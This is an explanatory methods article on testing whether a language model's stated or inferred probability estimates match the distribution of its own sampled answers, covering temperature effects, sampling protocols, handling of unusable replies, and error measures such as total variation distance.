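# Do a language model's probability estimates match its own outputs? How to compare predicted and observed answer distributions

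## The output distribution, the stated distribution and what it means for them to agree

Most language models give varying answers to the same question. You can estimate how likely a particular answer is by running the model many times and counting how often that answer appears, or by asking the model for a probability. Both methods give a probability distribution over the same answers, but the two distributions may not match. Researchers compare them to find out whether models can accurately predict their own behaviour, and whether a model that can describe a spread of opinions can also stand in for the people who hold them.

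*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If the same model is asked what the second letter of its answer would be, it should predict "a" with probability 70% and "e" with 30%, because "cat" and "bat" have an "a" there and "bear" has an "e". A model that put 95% on "a" would identify the more common letter but overestimate how often it comes up.

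### Where the 60% comes from

A model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step it computes a score for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the conversion with a customer-service system that must choose among four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising the number e to the power of each score gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each result by their sum, about 19.1, gives the token probabilities, which are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

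A separate procedure, the decoder, then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Assuming for simplicity that each animal name is a single token, the probabilities can be laid out on a line from 0 to 1. "Cat" occupies the stretch up to 0.6, "bear" the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9, and "bat" the rest. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1, and the model outputs the animal whose stretch contains that number. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next one. Repeated sampling means giving the model the same prompt many times, without including its earlier answers, and recording each output.

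Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before a token is drawn. The decoder divides every token's score by the temperature T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. If a model has just two possible answers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the squares are 0.49 and 0.09. These sum to 0.58, so the new probabilities are 0.49/0.58 and 0.09/0.58, or about 84% and 16%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 100%, and as T becomes very large, both probabilities approach 50%.

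The second letter in the animal example also splits 70/30, and it is tempting to conclude that it too moves to 84/16. It does not, because temperature acts on tokens, and the tokens here are the animals. One has to adjust the three animals first and add up the letters afterwards:

| Temperature | "cat" | "bear" | "bat" | second letter is "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
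| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 67% |

Lowering the temperature can make the most common letter less common if several weaker answers share that letter. If the model named "bear" in 40% of runs at temperature 1, and "cat" and "bat" in 30% each, the second letter would be "a" in 60% of runs. At temperature 0 the model would output "bear" every time, so the second letter would never be "a".

Longer answers complicate this further because the decoder applies the temperature one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro give a toy model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first choice is almost even, at 51% to 49%. If the model picks the likelier first token, the second choice is also almost even, but if it picks the other, the second is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature makes each choice less random, but it also makes the model more likely to pick the first token that leaves the second choice almost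 even. As a result, over part of the temperature range, the entropy of the whole text (a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is) rises as the temperature falls.

A model therefore has an output distribution only for a given prompt and settings. Temperature is one of several such settings. Another, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, it would remove "bat" and bring "a" down to 67%.

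Users cannot choose the temperature on many recent commercial models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the value 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, lists temperature among the settings that no longer affect Claude Opus 4.7. Users of newer models can often choose how much the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, reasoning is always on in that model and an "effort" setting controls its depth. The default is medium, whereas it was high in the previous model, Opus 5. A researcher who repeats an Opus 5 experiment on Opus 5.5 without specifying the effort therefore changes both the model and the effort level. Users also cannot control how a provider batches requests together, which Hydari and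 Iqbal note can shift token probabilities slightly even when the prompt looks the same.

### The distributions to compare

The *output distribution* is the set of true probabilities that a model, at fixed settings, will give an answer in each category. Categories are mutually exclusive classes of answers, such as "second letter is a". *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines the probability of an outcome as the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that state it. If "Cat" and "cat." count as the same answer, the sum includes both texts. If the model reasons before answering, the sum also includes every line of reasoning that ends in "cat".

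That sum usually has too many terms to compute. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. Researchers therefore estimate the output distribution from *observed frequencies*, the share of answers in each category over a finite number of runs. In 20 runs of the animal prompt, the letter "a" might come up 13 times, or 65%, even though its true probability is 70%.

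A *stated distribution* is the set of probabilities a model writes out when asked how likely it is to give each answer, for example "a: 70%, e: 30%". Researchers can also obtain an *inferred distribution* from the model's predictions without any written percentages. They either read the token probabilities behind a single predicted letter or ask the model the question about the second letter many times and count the replies. Binder and colleagues counted replies, sampling the model 20 times at temperature 1 on each original prompt and 20 times on the question about that prompt.

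The stated and output distributions agree when they give each category the same probability. If a model states 90% for "a" and 10% for "e", but its output distribution is 70% "a" and 30% "e", the stated probability is 20 percentage points too high for "a" and 20 too low for "e". Both distributions come from the model, so whether the prediction is right doesn't depend on any outside fact.

### Agreement, calibration and coherence

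Researchers also test a model's probabilities for calibration and coherence, and it is easy to mistake the result of one test for that of another. *Calibration* means that the probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated model gives 70% happen. *Coherence* means that the probabilities obey the rules of probability. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, and "A and B" cannot be more likely than A alone. The terms are not used uniformly in the literature. Binder and colleagues use "calibration" for a match between a model's predictions and its own behaviour, which doesn't show whether the model is right about the world.

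A model can predict its own answers accurately and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in 70% of runs and "Canberra" in 30% when asked for the capital of Australia, and it predicts exactly these shares. The prediction matches its answers perfectly, but 70% is far too high as a level of confidence that Sydney is the capital. A model that behaved like this throughout a quiz would fail a calibration test.

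A probability can also be correct about the world but wrong about the model's own outputs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to flip an imaginary coin in 200 separate calls, and it answered "heads" in 85% of them. An estimate of 50% heads is correct for a fair coin but 35 percentage points too low for this model's answers.

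Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose it rains on 50% of days in one city and 70% in another. A forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain in both cities every day is calibrated, because rain follows 60% of those forecasts. If the same forecaster correctly puts the chance of a dry day at 50% in the first city and 30% in the second, the forecasts add up to 110% for the first city and 90% for the second.

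Coherence on its own is a weak requirement. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) describe someone who assigns a fair coin a 0.6 probability of heads and 0.4 of tails. These probabilities are coherent because they sum to 1, but they are wrong about the coin and would also be wrong about GPT-4o's flips.

A stated distribution that matches the output distribution in every category must be coherent, because the shares in the output distribution sum to 1. If only some of the predictions match, the stated distribution may be incoherent. For example, a model may correctly give "a" a probability of 70% and then, in a separate conversation, give 40% to "any letter other than a", for a total of 110%.

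Some tasks require a model to judge what is true as well as to predict what it would itself output, which is called self-prediction. For example, the chance that a model will answer a quiz question correctly depends on both what it will output and which answer is right. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes the uncertainty about the right answer by including it in the prompt, so the model only has to estimate how often its own answer would match. In one example, a reading question from a benchmark for social bias, the model chose "not enough information" in all five sampled runs, but the correct answer was a different option. Its observed accuracy was therefore zero, and an estimate near zero would have been a good self-prediction even though the model answered the question wrong every time.

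### How Zhu and Griffiths tested coherence

Researchers can measure coherence without knowing any true probability. Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. For each pair, A and B, they asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that probability theory requires to be zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). They ran the models at temperatures 0 and 1, repeating each query five times at temperature 1.

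The more the added terms in the sum outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the total was from zero, a pattern psychologists had already found in people. One explanation Zhu and Griffiths favour is that each judgment is a compromise between the underlying probability and a prior centred on 50%. Suppose, for example, that every reply equals 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. If the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B without A" and 0.7 for "A or B", the replies are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66. The sum P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) should be zero but is 0.1, because two terms add the extra 0.1 and only one subtracts it. Larger models and lower temperatures produced smaller errors on average, though no model was perfectly coherent.

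Elementary violations have since become less common. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five newer models broke the rule that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A in 0% to 10% of cases, with three of the five at 0% in English. Harder tests still expose problems. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models records from which they had to infer an unstated fact, such as whether a news source is careful or careless. He asked for the probability of a claim directly, and also for the probabilities needed to calculate it. In the news example, these are the probability that the source is careful, the probability of the claim if it is careful, and the probability of the claim if it is careless. The direct and calculated figures differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed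 larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

Within every model, less consistent answers also tended to be further from the truth. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, because when two ways of estimating the same probability give different results, at least one result must be wrong.

Results of this kind depend on how the researcher obtains the probabilities. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B violated this rule by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. An inferred and a stated distribution from one model can therefore differ, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

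### What a stated distribution is about

The line "cat 60%, bear 30%, bat 10%" could answer at least three different questions, and it may be right for one but wrong for another.

A stated probability could be about the world. A user might want to know which animal left the tracks in the garden, or how often each word occurs in English text. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) distinguishes these two when it discusses Verbalized Sampling, a technique in which a model writes several responses at once and attaches a probability to each. The technique's developers compared such probabilities for names of states, countries and programming languages with how often each name occurs in a body of text. That frequency differs from both the probability that an event occurs and how often the model itself would give the name.

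The line could instead repeat a target distribution from the user's prompt. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The model gave 70/30 when asked to describe the distribution, but chose A in all 200 calls when asked to make one choice per call. Its description matches the target but differs from its outputs by 30 percentage points in each category. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the user took the description to mean.

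A stated distribution is directly a claim about the model's outputs only when the question is about the model's own future answers. Binder and colleagues ask for such a self-prediction by quoting a prompt and asking what the second character of the model's response would be if someone had given it that prompt. A prompt in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents an ethical dilemma and tells the model to "predict the probability distribution that your future self will output" after reasoning step by step. In that task, however, the future self outputs another pair of probabilities, so the prediction is about a later stated distribution, and counting how often the model chooses each action cannot verify it.

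Another task in the same work asks for a particular word of the model's future answer and specifies "at temperature 0". A question about the model's output needs to specify the temperature because the right answer can depend on it. For the animal prompt, the correct prediction for "a" is 70% at temperature 1 and 80% at temperature 0.5.

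## How to obtain both distributions from a model

A researcher can estimate a model's output distribution by running the same prompt many times or by reading the model's token probabilities. Asking for a long list of draws in a single reply takes less compute, but it measures something different. The researcher then compares the output distribution with a predicted distribution, which the model states or the researcher infers.

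### Running the prompt many times

For the animal example, the prompt is "Name an animal. Reply with one word." The researcher sends it repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and counts the answers. This also works for models that reason before they answer, because each run generates its own reasoning and answer.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam et al., 2025) used this method on survey questions and called it "self-random". It asked the model each question five times at temperature 0.7, and the model replied each time with the number of one answer option. Five runs can only produce shares in steps of 20 percentage points, so if the true probability of an option is 70%, the estimate is off by at least 10 points. Counts at temperature 0.7 are also not comparable with a prediction for temperature 1, since a 70/30 split between two single-token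 options at temperature 1 becomes about 77/23 at 0.7.

In a variant called "paraphrase", Kambhatla and colleagues asked each question in five wordings, once each. The result is an average over the wordings, which may not describe any one of them. If a model always agreed with a statement in one wording and always disagreed in the other four, the measured agreement would be 20%, even though the model's answer to each prompt never varied.

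The order of the options raises the same issue. Suppose a model picks "cat" over "bear" in 80% of runs when "cat" comes first and in 60% when it comes second. Shuffling the order gives 70%. A researcher who wants to separate the choice of animal from the effect of position can use this figure, but the model's prediction must then also be about shuffled lists.

### Reading token probabilities

A prompt suited to this method is "Which animal do you prefer? A: cat. B: bear. Reply with only the letter." The researcher makes one call and looks up the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply. Interfaces often report these probabilities as natural logarithms, so a value of −0.36 means a probability of e^−0.36, or about 70%.

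These probabilities equal the long-run frequencies only if the first token determines the category, the model writes no reasoning before it, and the probabilities are for the same settings as the runs. When all three conditions hold, the method gives the output distribution without sampling error.

The first condition often fails for free answers. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "bear" into "b" and "ear", and "bat" into "b" and "at". The first token is then "cat" with probability 60% or "b" with probability 40%, so the researcher also needs the probability of "ear" after "b" to calculate the probability of "bear". If it is 75%, "bear" has a probability of 40% × 75% = 30%.

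This takes a lot of compute when there are many answers. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, wanted distributions over 300 airports, whose three-letter codes can each take up several tokens. They calculated that each distribution would require 300 to 900 passes through the model. Most providers also report probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

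The condition can fail even with lettered options. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 50%, "B" with 30% and "The" with 20%, because some replies begin "The answer is". Researchers commonly rescale the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1, as Kambhatla and colleagues did in a smaller test on four Llama models. In this example, rescaling gives 62.5% for "A" and 37.5% for "B". But if every reply that starts with "The" chooses B, the true split is 50/50.

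Reasoning breaks the second condition because the answer probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model has written. Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning lead to a 99% probability of "A" and the other half to 1%. Measuring the probability after one line of reasoning gives 99% or 1%, but the model answers "A" in 50% of runs. The researcher has to average the probability over many lines of reasoning to estimate that 50%.

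*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) avoids token probabilities, partly because not every model exposes them and partly because they can be poorly calibrated. Poor calibration matters when comparing models with people, as that study does, but not when measuring the model's own output distribution, because under the three conditions the token probabilities are that distribution.

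### Asking for many draws in one reply

If you ask a model in a single call to "Name 1,000 animals, choosing each one independently of the others", it generates each item with all the earlier items in its context, so the draws are not independent, unlike those from 1,000 separate calls. Suppose a model always answers "heads" when asked for one coin flip, but alternates between heads and tails when it writes a list. The list contains 50% heads, whereas separate calls give 100%.

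In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) compared the two methods on 11 models. They told the models to draw from 15 standard probability distributions, such as a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 draws in one reply and another 1,000 from separate calls, and tested whether each set could plausibly have come from the requested distribution. With a single reply, the median model passed on about one of the 15 distributions (7%). With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none.

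Both results were poor, but the lists came closer to the target. A researcher who used lists to estimate the output distribution would therefore overestimate how well the model's separate answers follow an instruction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier items help at first, because later ones can offset an imbalance, but that errors build up as the list grows.

Another, more basic problem with long lists is that models often don't produce them as requested. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models for 1,024 random numbers in one reply. They typically returned the wrong amount, and some replies contained more than 10,000 numbers. Qwen3 models tended to abbreviate the list with an ellipsis, which left no complete set of draws to count. In one transcript, the model wrote that it would run a random-number script and paste in the output. If a model actually does this,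 the numbers come from the script rather than from the model's own choices.

### Asking for a written distribution

A researcher can obtain a stated distribution by asking the model, "Suppose you were asked to name an animal and your answer was sampled at temperature 1. How likely is each of these outcomes for the second letter of your answer: 'a', 'e' or something else? Give three percentages that sum to 100."

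Researchers have several ways of getting replies in a usable format. Liu and colleagues showed the model five examples of distributions in the format they wanted. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, prompted the model to choose a label for a text, then assign a confidence to that label, and finally output only the probabilities of all the labels. Even then, the percentages may not sum to 100.

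A prompt can produce a well-formatted reply to the wrong question. To get written distributions, Kambhatla and colleagues ask the model "What percentage of people would respond" with each option, but their self-random prompt asks "Would you respond" with them. This difference isn't a problem in their study because they compare both results with human survey data. But a gap between the two results would not show that a model had misjudged its own answers, because the written percentages predict how people would answer.

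Written distributions also vary from call to call because they are sampled text. Kambhatla and colleagues averaged three replies per question and found little variation between them. Huang and colleagues examined this variation in more detail in their October 2026 study. They gave nine open-weight models a list of 300 US airports and a departure airport, and asked them to write out travel plans for the next 12 months with a probability for each destination. Most tests also included a short description of a traveller. They repeated each request up to 20 times at temperature 0.2, and ran similar tests with 300 restaurants and 300 household products.

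The most likely destinations were fairly stable across replies. Huang and colleagues compared 74 pairs of replies from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering four departure airports, and the five most likely destinations were identical in 36 pairs. The less likely destinations varied more. For departures from Indianapolis, the first reply gave some probability to 19 airports, but the 20 replies together included 32. A few replies are therefore enough to identify the most likely destinations but not to describe the rest of the distribution, which held 37% to 40% of the probability.

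The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was much less consistent. Its first reply included 29 airports, and 20 replies together included 100. Huang and colleagues measured the difference between replies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on their scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The average was 0.48 for the 8B model, 0.17 for the 70B model and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 405B. Replies still varied somewhat at temperature 0, which they attribute to small rounding differences in the graphics processors.

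The order of the list also had some effect. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the airports into 15 orders, Chicago O'Hare was among the five most likely destinations in all 15, but Denver was in only ten. Changing the model had a larger effect. Across 20 traveller profiles, the 70B and 405B models agreed on the most likely destination only 30% of the time.

A model's written distribution can be stable and still differ from the distribution of its separate answers. In a pilot test, Huang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B choose a single destination from Indianapolis in 300 separate calls. At temperature 0.2, it chose O'Hare every time. At temperature 1, it chose O'Hare in 97% of calls and Midway, also in Chicago, in 3%. Its written distributions covered about 35 destinations and put 58% of the probability on the top five at temperature 0.2 and 46% at temperature 1.

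Huang and colleagues conclude that single choices do not capture the structure of the distribution. But the 300 choices are the relevant evidence for a study of the model's own outputs, and in them the model almost always names O'Hare. The written distributions measure something different, since a traveller who would name Chicago first may still plan trips to Orlando and Denver within the year.

Researchers who average written distributions should also report how much the distributions vary. Suppose half of the replies to the animal question put 90% on "a" and the other half put 50%. The average is 70%, which matches the output distribution, although every reply is wrong by 20 percentage points.

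### Counting single predictions

A researcher can obtain an inferred distribution by asking the model a question such as "Suppose someone asked you to name an animal. What would the second letter of your answer be? Reply with one letter." The researcher asks it many times, each time in a new conversation, and counts how often the model gives each letter.

Binder and colleagues asked about a property of the answer because asking for the answer itself would be too easy. A model could ignore the words around the quoted prompt and respond to the prompt directly. The researchers also did not let the models reason before predicting, because they hypothesized that basic introspection doesn't require it. Without this rule, a model could write down an animal and read off its second letter, and the counts might then match only because the model had already answered the prompt.

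The main weakness of this method is that it asks for one letter instead of a distribution. If the model answers "a" 70% of the time, the best strategy is to predict "a" in every call. Those predictions would be right 70% of the time, but the inferred distribution would be 100% "a", which is 30 percentage points too high. Predictions that split 70/30 would match the output distribution perfectly, but they would agree with separately sampled answers only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher who wants to know whether the model can estimate frequencies should therefore also ask for percentages.

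Temperature can also create a mismatch. At temperature 1, the model's single-letter predictions correctly split 70/30 in favor of "a". At temperature 0.5, the predictions shift to 84% "a" because temperature acts directly on the letter tokens, but only 80% of the animals the model names have "a" as their second letter.

### Sorting answers into categories

Free-form answers rarely fall into neat classes, so the researcher has to define a property that has exactly one value for every possible answer, then add up the shares of all answers with the same value, as with "cat" and "bat".

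Small differences in the definition can change the result. Suppose 100 runs produce "cat" 52 times, "A cat" 8 times, "bear" 30 times and "bat" 10 times. The second letter of the animal's name is "a" in 70 runs, but the second *character* of the reply is "a" in only 62, because "A cat" has a space there. The question about the model's answer must use the same definition as the program that sorts the answers.

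Huang and colleagues had a larger version of this problem. Most of their models wrote airport codes such as "ATL", but some gave the airport's full name with the code in brackets. Before they converted everything to codes, models with different formats appeared to have no destinations in common. After the conversion, pairs of models typically shared 15 to 30 destinations.

Binder and colleagues use properties such as whether a number is even, whether the model chose one of two listed options, and whether it picked the more wealth-seeking option. A simple program can sort these answers if the researcher labels the options in advance. A person or another model may need to sort longer answers, and sorting errors create a mismatch even when the model's estimate is correct. If the true split is 70/30 and the sorter puts 10% of each category's answers into the other, the observed split is 66/34.

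The categories also need to cover every answer. The second letter of "horse" is "o", so the list needs an "other" category or a separate category for each letter. Broad categories can hide errors. A model that predicts "cat" 40%, "bear" 30% and "bat" 30% is wrong about "cat" and "bat" by 20 percentage points each, in opposite directions, so its prediction for the second letter is still exactly right.

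### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies are unusable because the model refuses, asks for clarification, or writes something that the sorting program cannot read. Suppose we ask a model a quiz question 100 times and get 63 correct replies, 27 wrong ones and 10 unusable ones. The table shows how four rules for handling the unusable replies change the comparison with a prediction that 70% or 60% of the model's answers would be correct.

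| Rule for the 10 unusable replies | Observed share correct | Error if the model predicted 70% | Error if the model predicted 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 70% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Count them as wrong | 63% | 7 points | 3 points |
| Assume the worst case | 63% or 73%, whichever is further from the prediction | 7 points | 13 points |
| Give them their own category | 63%, with 27% wrong and 10% unusable | 7 points | 3 points |

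The choice of rule can thus decide which prediction looks better. Excluding the unusable replies favours 70%, and counting them as wrong favours 60%.

Counting unusable replies as wrong makes sense for a quiz, but not for the animal prompt, where no answer is wrong. Putting them in a separate category preserves the most information. It is also the most natural choice for studying how the model behaves, because refusals are part of its behaviour. For a fair test, the prompt must list "no usable answer" as a category, or the model's prediction will leave out that 10%.

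Researchers also need a rule for scoring unreadable predictions. Suppose a researcher requests ten written distributions and can read eight, which have an average error of 10 points on a scale where the largest possible error is 100. Excluding the two unreadable ones leaves the average at 10 points, but assigning each the maximum error raises it to (8 × 10 + 2 × 100)/10 = 28 points.

Studies commonly exclude failed cases. Wang and colleagues repeated failed requests, sometimes with a slightly altered prompt, and then dropped the cases that still failed. Of 2,000 texts expressing emotions, this left 1,993 for Claude 2, 2,000 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1,984 for Mixtral. To compare the models fairly, they also reported results on the 1,977 texts that remained for all three.

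The losses can be much larger. Kambhatla and colleagues obtained written distributions from Llama 3.2 11B for only 32% of the questions from a US opinion survey, although the model gave usable single answers to all of them. The researcher should then compare the two methods only on the questions that both cover, but the result may not hold for the rest, because a model may refuse some kinds of question more often than others.

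Repeating a request until it succeeds excludes the failures from the results. Huang and colleagues needed 179 attempts to get 20 valid distributions from Mistral Small 24B, which often produced clarifying questions instead. Those 20 distributions describe only the 11% of replies that were usable.

Many failures also come from the researcher's own software. Huang and colleagues' first program could read only 3 of 20 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, because the model mixed the requested data with ordinary text or reached the 1,024-token limit. After they improved the program and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, it could read all 20, and the number of different destinations rose from 27 to 131.

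### A step-by-step protocol

1. Write the original prompt and define the categories before collecting any answers. Include categories for "other" and "no usable answer", and choose a rule for unreadable predictions.
2. Write the prediction prompt. It should quote the original prompt exactly, ask about the model's own answer, name the same categories and specify the temperature.
3. Fix the settings for both prompts: the exact model version, temperature, top-k or similar limits, reasoning effort, system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) and maximum reply length. Switch off web search and code execution unless they are part of what you are studying.
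4. Start a new conversation for every call, and turn off any memory feature that carries information from one conversation to another. The model must not see its earlier answers or predictions.
5. If the prompt lists options, shuffle their order from call to call and record each order. Sort the answers by the content of the option and not by its letter. Tell the model in the prediction prompt that the order will vary.
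6. Try both prompts a few times and read the replies in full. Correct the sorting program or the wording now, and discard these trial runs.
7. Run the original prompt many times. Use token probabilities instead only if the first token settles the category, no reasoning comes before it, and you can match the settings.
8. Run the prediction prompt many times as well, alternating with the original prompt so that any change on the provider's side affects both. Keep every written distribution and not just the average.
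9. Sort all the answers with the same program, then check a random sample by hand.
10. Report the settings, the dates, the full prompts, the number of calls and the number of unusable replies to each prompt. If there are more than a few unusable replies, give the result under at least two of the rules.

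## How to add up errors over categories

Comparing two distributions starts with the error for each category, which is the stated probability minus the observed frequency. Suppose that over many runs a model answered "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, but had stated 80%, 15% and 5%.

| | "cat" | "bear" | "bat" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Observed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
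| Error | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The errors add up to zero, as they would for any prediction, however bad, because both distributions total 1. If the model had stated 100% for "bat", the errors would be −0.60, −0.30 and +0.90, which also sum to zero. A plain sum or average of the errors therefore cannot measure how well the distributions agree. Within one category, the sign of the error still shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates that answer.

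To combine the errors, one first drops the signs. The absolute errors here sum to 0.40, and researchers turn this sum into a score in two main ways. Half of it is the *total variation distance*, 0.20. Dividing it by the number of categories instead gives the *mean category error*, 0.40/3 or about 0.133. If there are K categories, and s and f are the stated probability and observed frequency of each, then:

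- total variation distance = ½ × the sum of |s − f|
- mean category error = (1/K) × the sum of |s − f|

The two are equal when there are only two categories. With more, the mean category error is smaller.

### Why total variation distance halves the sum

To turn the stated distribution into the observed one, you would take 20 percentage points from "cat" and give 15 to "bear" and 5 to "bat". The sum of the absolute errors counts each point twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added, so halving the sum gives the amount moved.

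Political scientists do the same calculation when they compare parties' shares of the votes with their shares of the seats. *Was the 2015 election the most disproportional ever?*, from Democratic Audit, reports that some parties in the British parliament together held about 156 more seats than exact proportionality would have given them, and the others together held about 156 fewer. The absolute differences add up to about 312 seats, but only about 156 of the 650 seats, or 24%, would have to go to a different party to make the result proportional. This 24% is called the Loosemore–Hanby index, and it is the total variation distance between the vote shares and the seat shares.

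Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, also describe total variation distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, where an event can be any set of categories. In the example, the largest gap is for "cat", at 0.80 against 0.60, so the distance is 0.20. For any yes-or-no question about the animal, such as whether its name begins with "b", the stated and observed probabilities of "yes" therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points.

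Total variation distance is also the share of pairs that disagree when we draw one animal from each distribution and link the draws so that they agree as often as possible. Both draws can be "cat" in at most 60% of pairs, "bear" in at most 15%, and "bat" in at most 5%. They can therefore agree in at most 80% of pairs, and the remaining 20% is the total variation distance. If the draws were independent, they would agree in only 53% of pairs (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10).

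Gibbs and Su note that some authors define total variation distance as twice this amount. Two distributions with no category in common then have a distance of 2 instead of 1, so comparing results across papers requires knowing which definition each paper uses.

### Extra categories lower the mean category error

If the researcher adds seven animals that the model never names and gives zero probability, the absolute errors still sum to 0.40, so the total variation distance is still 0.20. But the mean category error falls from 0.133 to 0.04, because that sum is now divided by ten categories instead of three.

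Including categories with no error can greatly lower the mean category error. Suppose a model states 90% for "a" as the second letter and 10% for "e", but the observed frequencies are 70% and 30%. The mean error is 0.20 over those two categories. Over all 26 letters, it is 0.40/26, or about 0.015, which looks almost perfect.

Gallagher (1991), in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, objects that the Rae index makes an election with many small parties look more proportional than it was, because it averages the gap between votes and seats over the parties. Rae left out parties with less than 0.5% of the vote, but parties just above that limit still lower the average. In Luxembourg's 1979 election, the Loosemore–Hanby index was 9.0 percentage points and the Rae index, averaged over eight parties, was 2.2.

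The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. As described earlier, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose between options with given probabilities, making one choice per call. The table shows both measures for three of their tasks, calculated from the target and observed shares.

| Target | Observed in 200 calls | Total variation distance | Mean category error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
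| 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The two-option task has the best match by total variation distance, the measure Jang and colleagues report, but the worst by mean category error. This happens because the mean category error cannot exceed 2/K for K categories. Its maximum is 1 with two categories and 0.40 with five, so 0.24 on the last task is 60% of the maximum.

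The mean category error measures how far off a stated probability typically is for a category picked at random from the list. It is useful when every prompt has the same fixed categories and users care about each equally. A researcher who reports it should always give the number of categories.

### Merging categories can hide errors

Opposite errors about "cat" and "bat" cancel in a prediction of the second letter, which is "a" in both words. If a model's estimates are 50% "cat", 30% "bear" and 20% "bat", and the observed frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, the total variation distance is 0.10 for the animals but zero for the second letter.

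Merging categories can lower the total variation distance, as it does here, but can never raise it. If two categories have errors x and y, they add |x| + |y| to the sum of absolute errors when separate and |x + y| when merged. These amounts are equal unless x and y have opposite signs, in which case the errors at least partly cancel and |x + y| is smaller. The other categories' errors stay the same, so the total cannot rise. The same is true of any broader grouping, because it can be built by merging two categories at a time.

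When the two errors have opposite signs, the distance falls by the smaller absolute error. In the example, both absolute errors are 0.10, so the distance falls from 0.10 to zero.

Merging categories can raise the mean category error. In the first example, the model underestimated both "bear" and "bat", so merging them into "not cat" leaves the sum of absolute errors at 0.40. That sum is now divided by two categories instead of three, so the mean rises from 0.133 to 0.20.

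A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same categories for both. A distance of 0.05 for the second letter is not evidence that one model predicts its own answers better than another model with a distance of 0.10 for the animals themselves.

### Averaging over questions

Most studies use many questions, often with different numbers of answer options. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested how well models estimate the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. They calculated the total variation distance for each question, then averaged over questions and groups. A researcher could also calculate the mean category error for each question and average those means, or pool the categories from all the questions and take one average.

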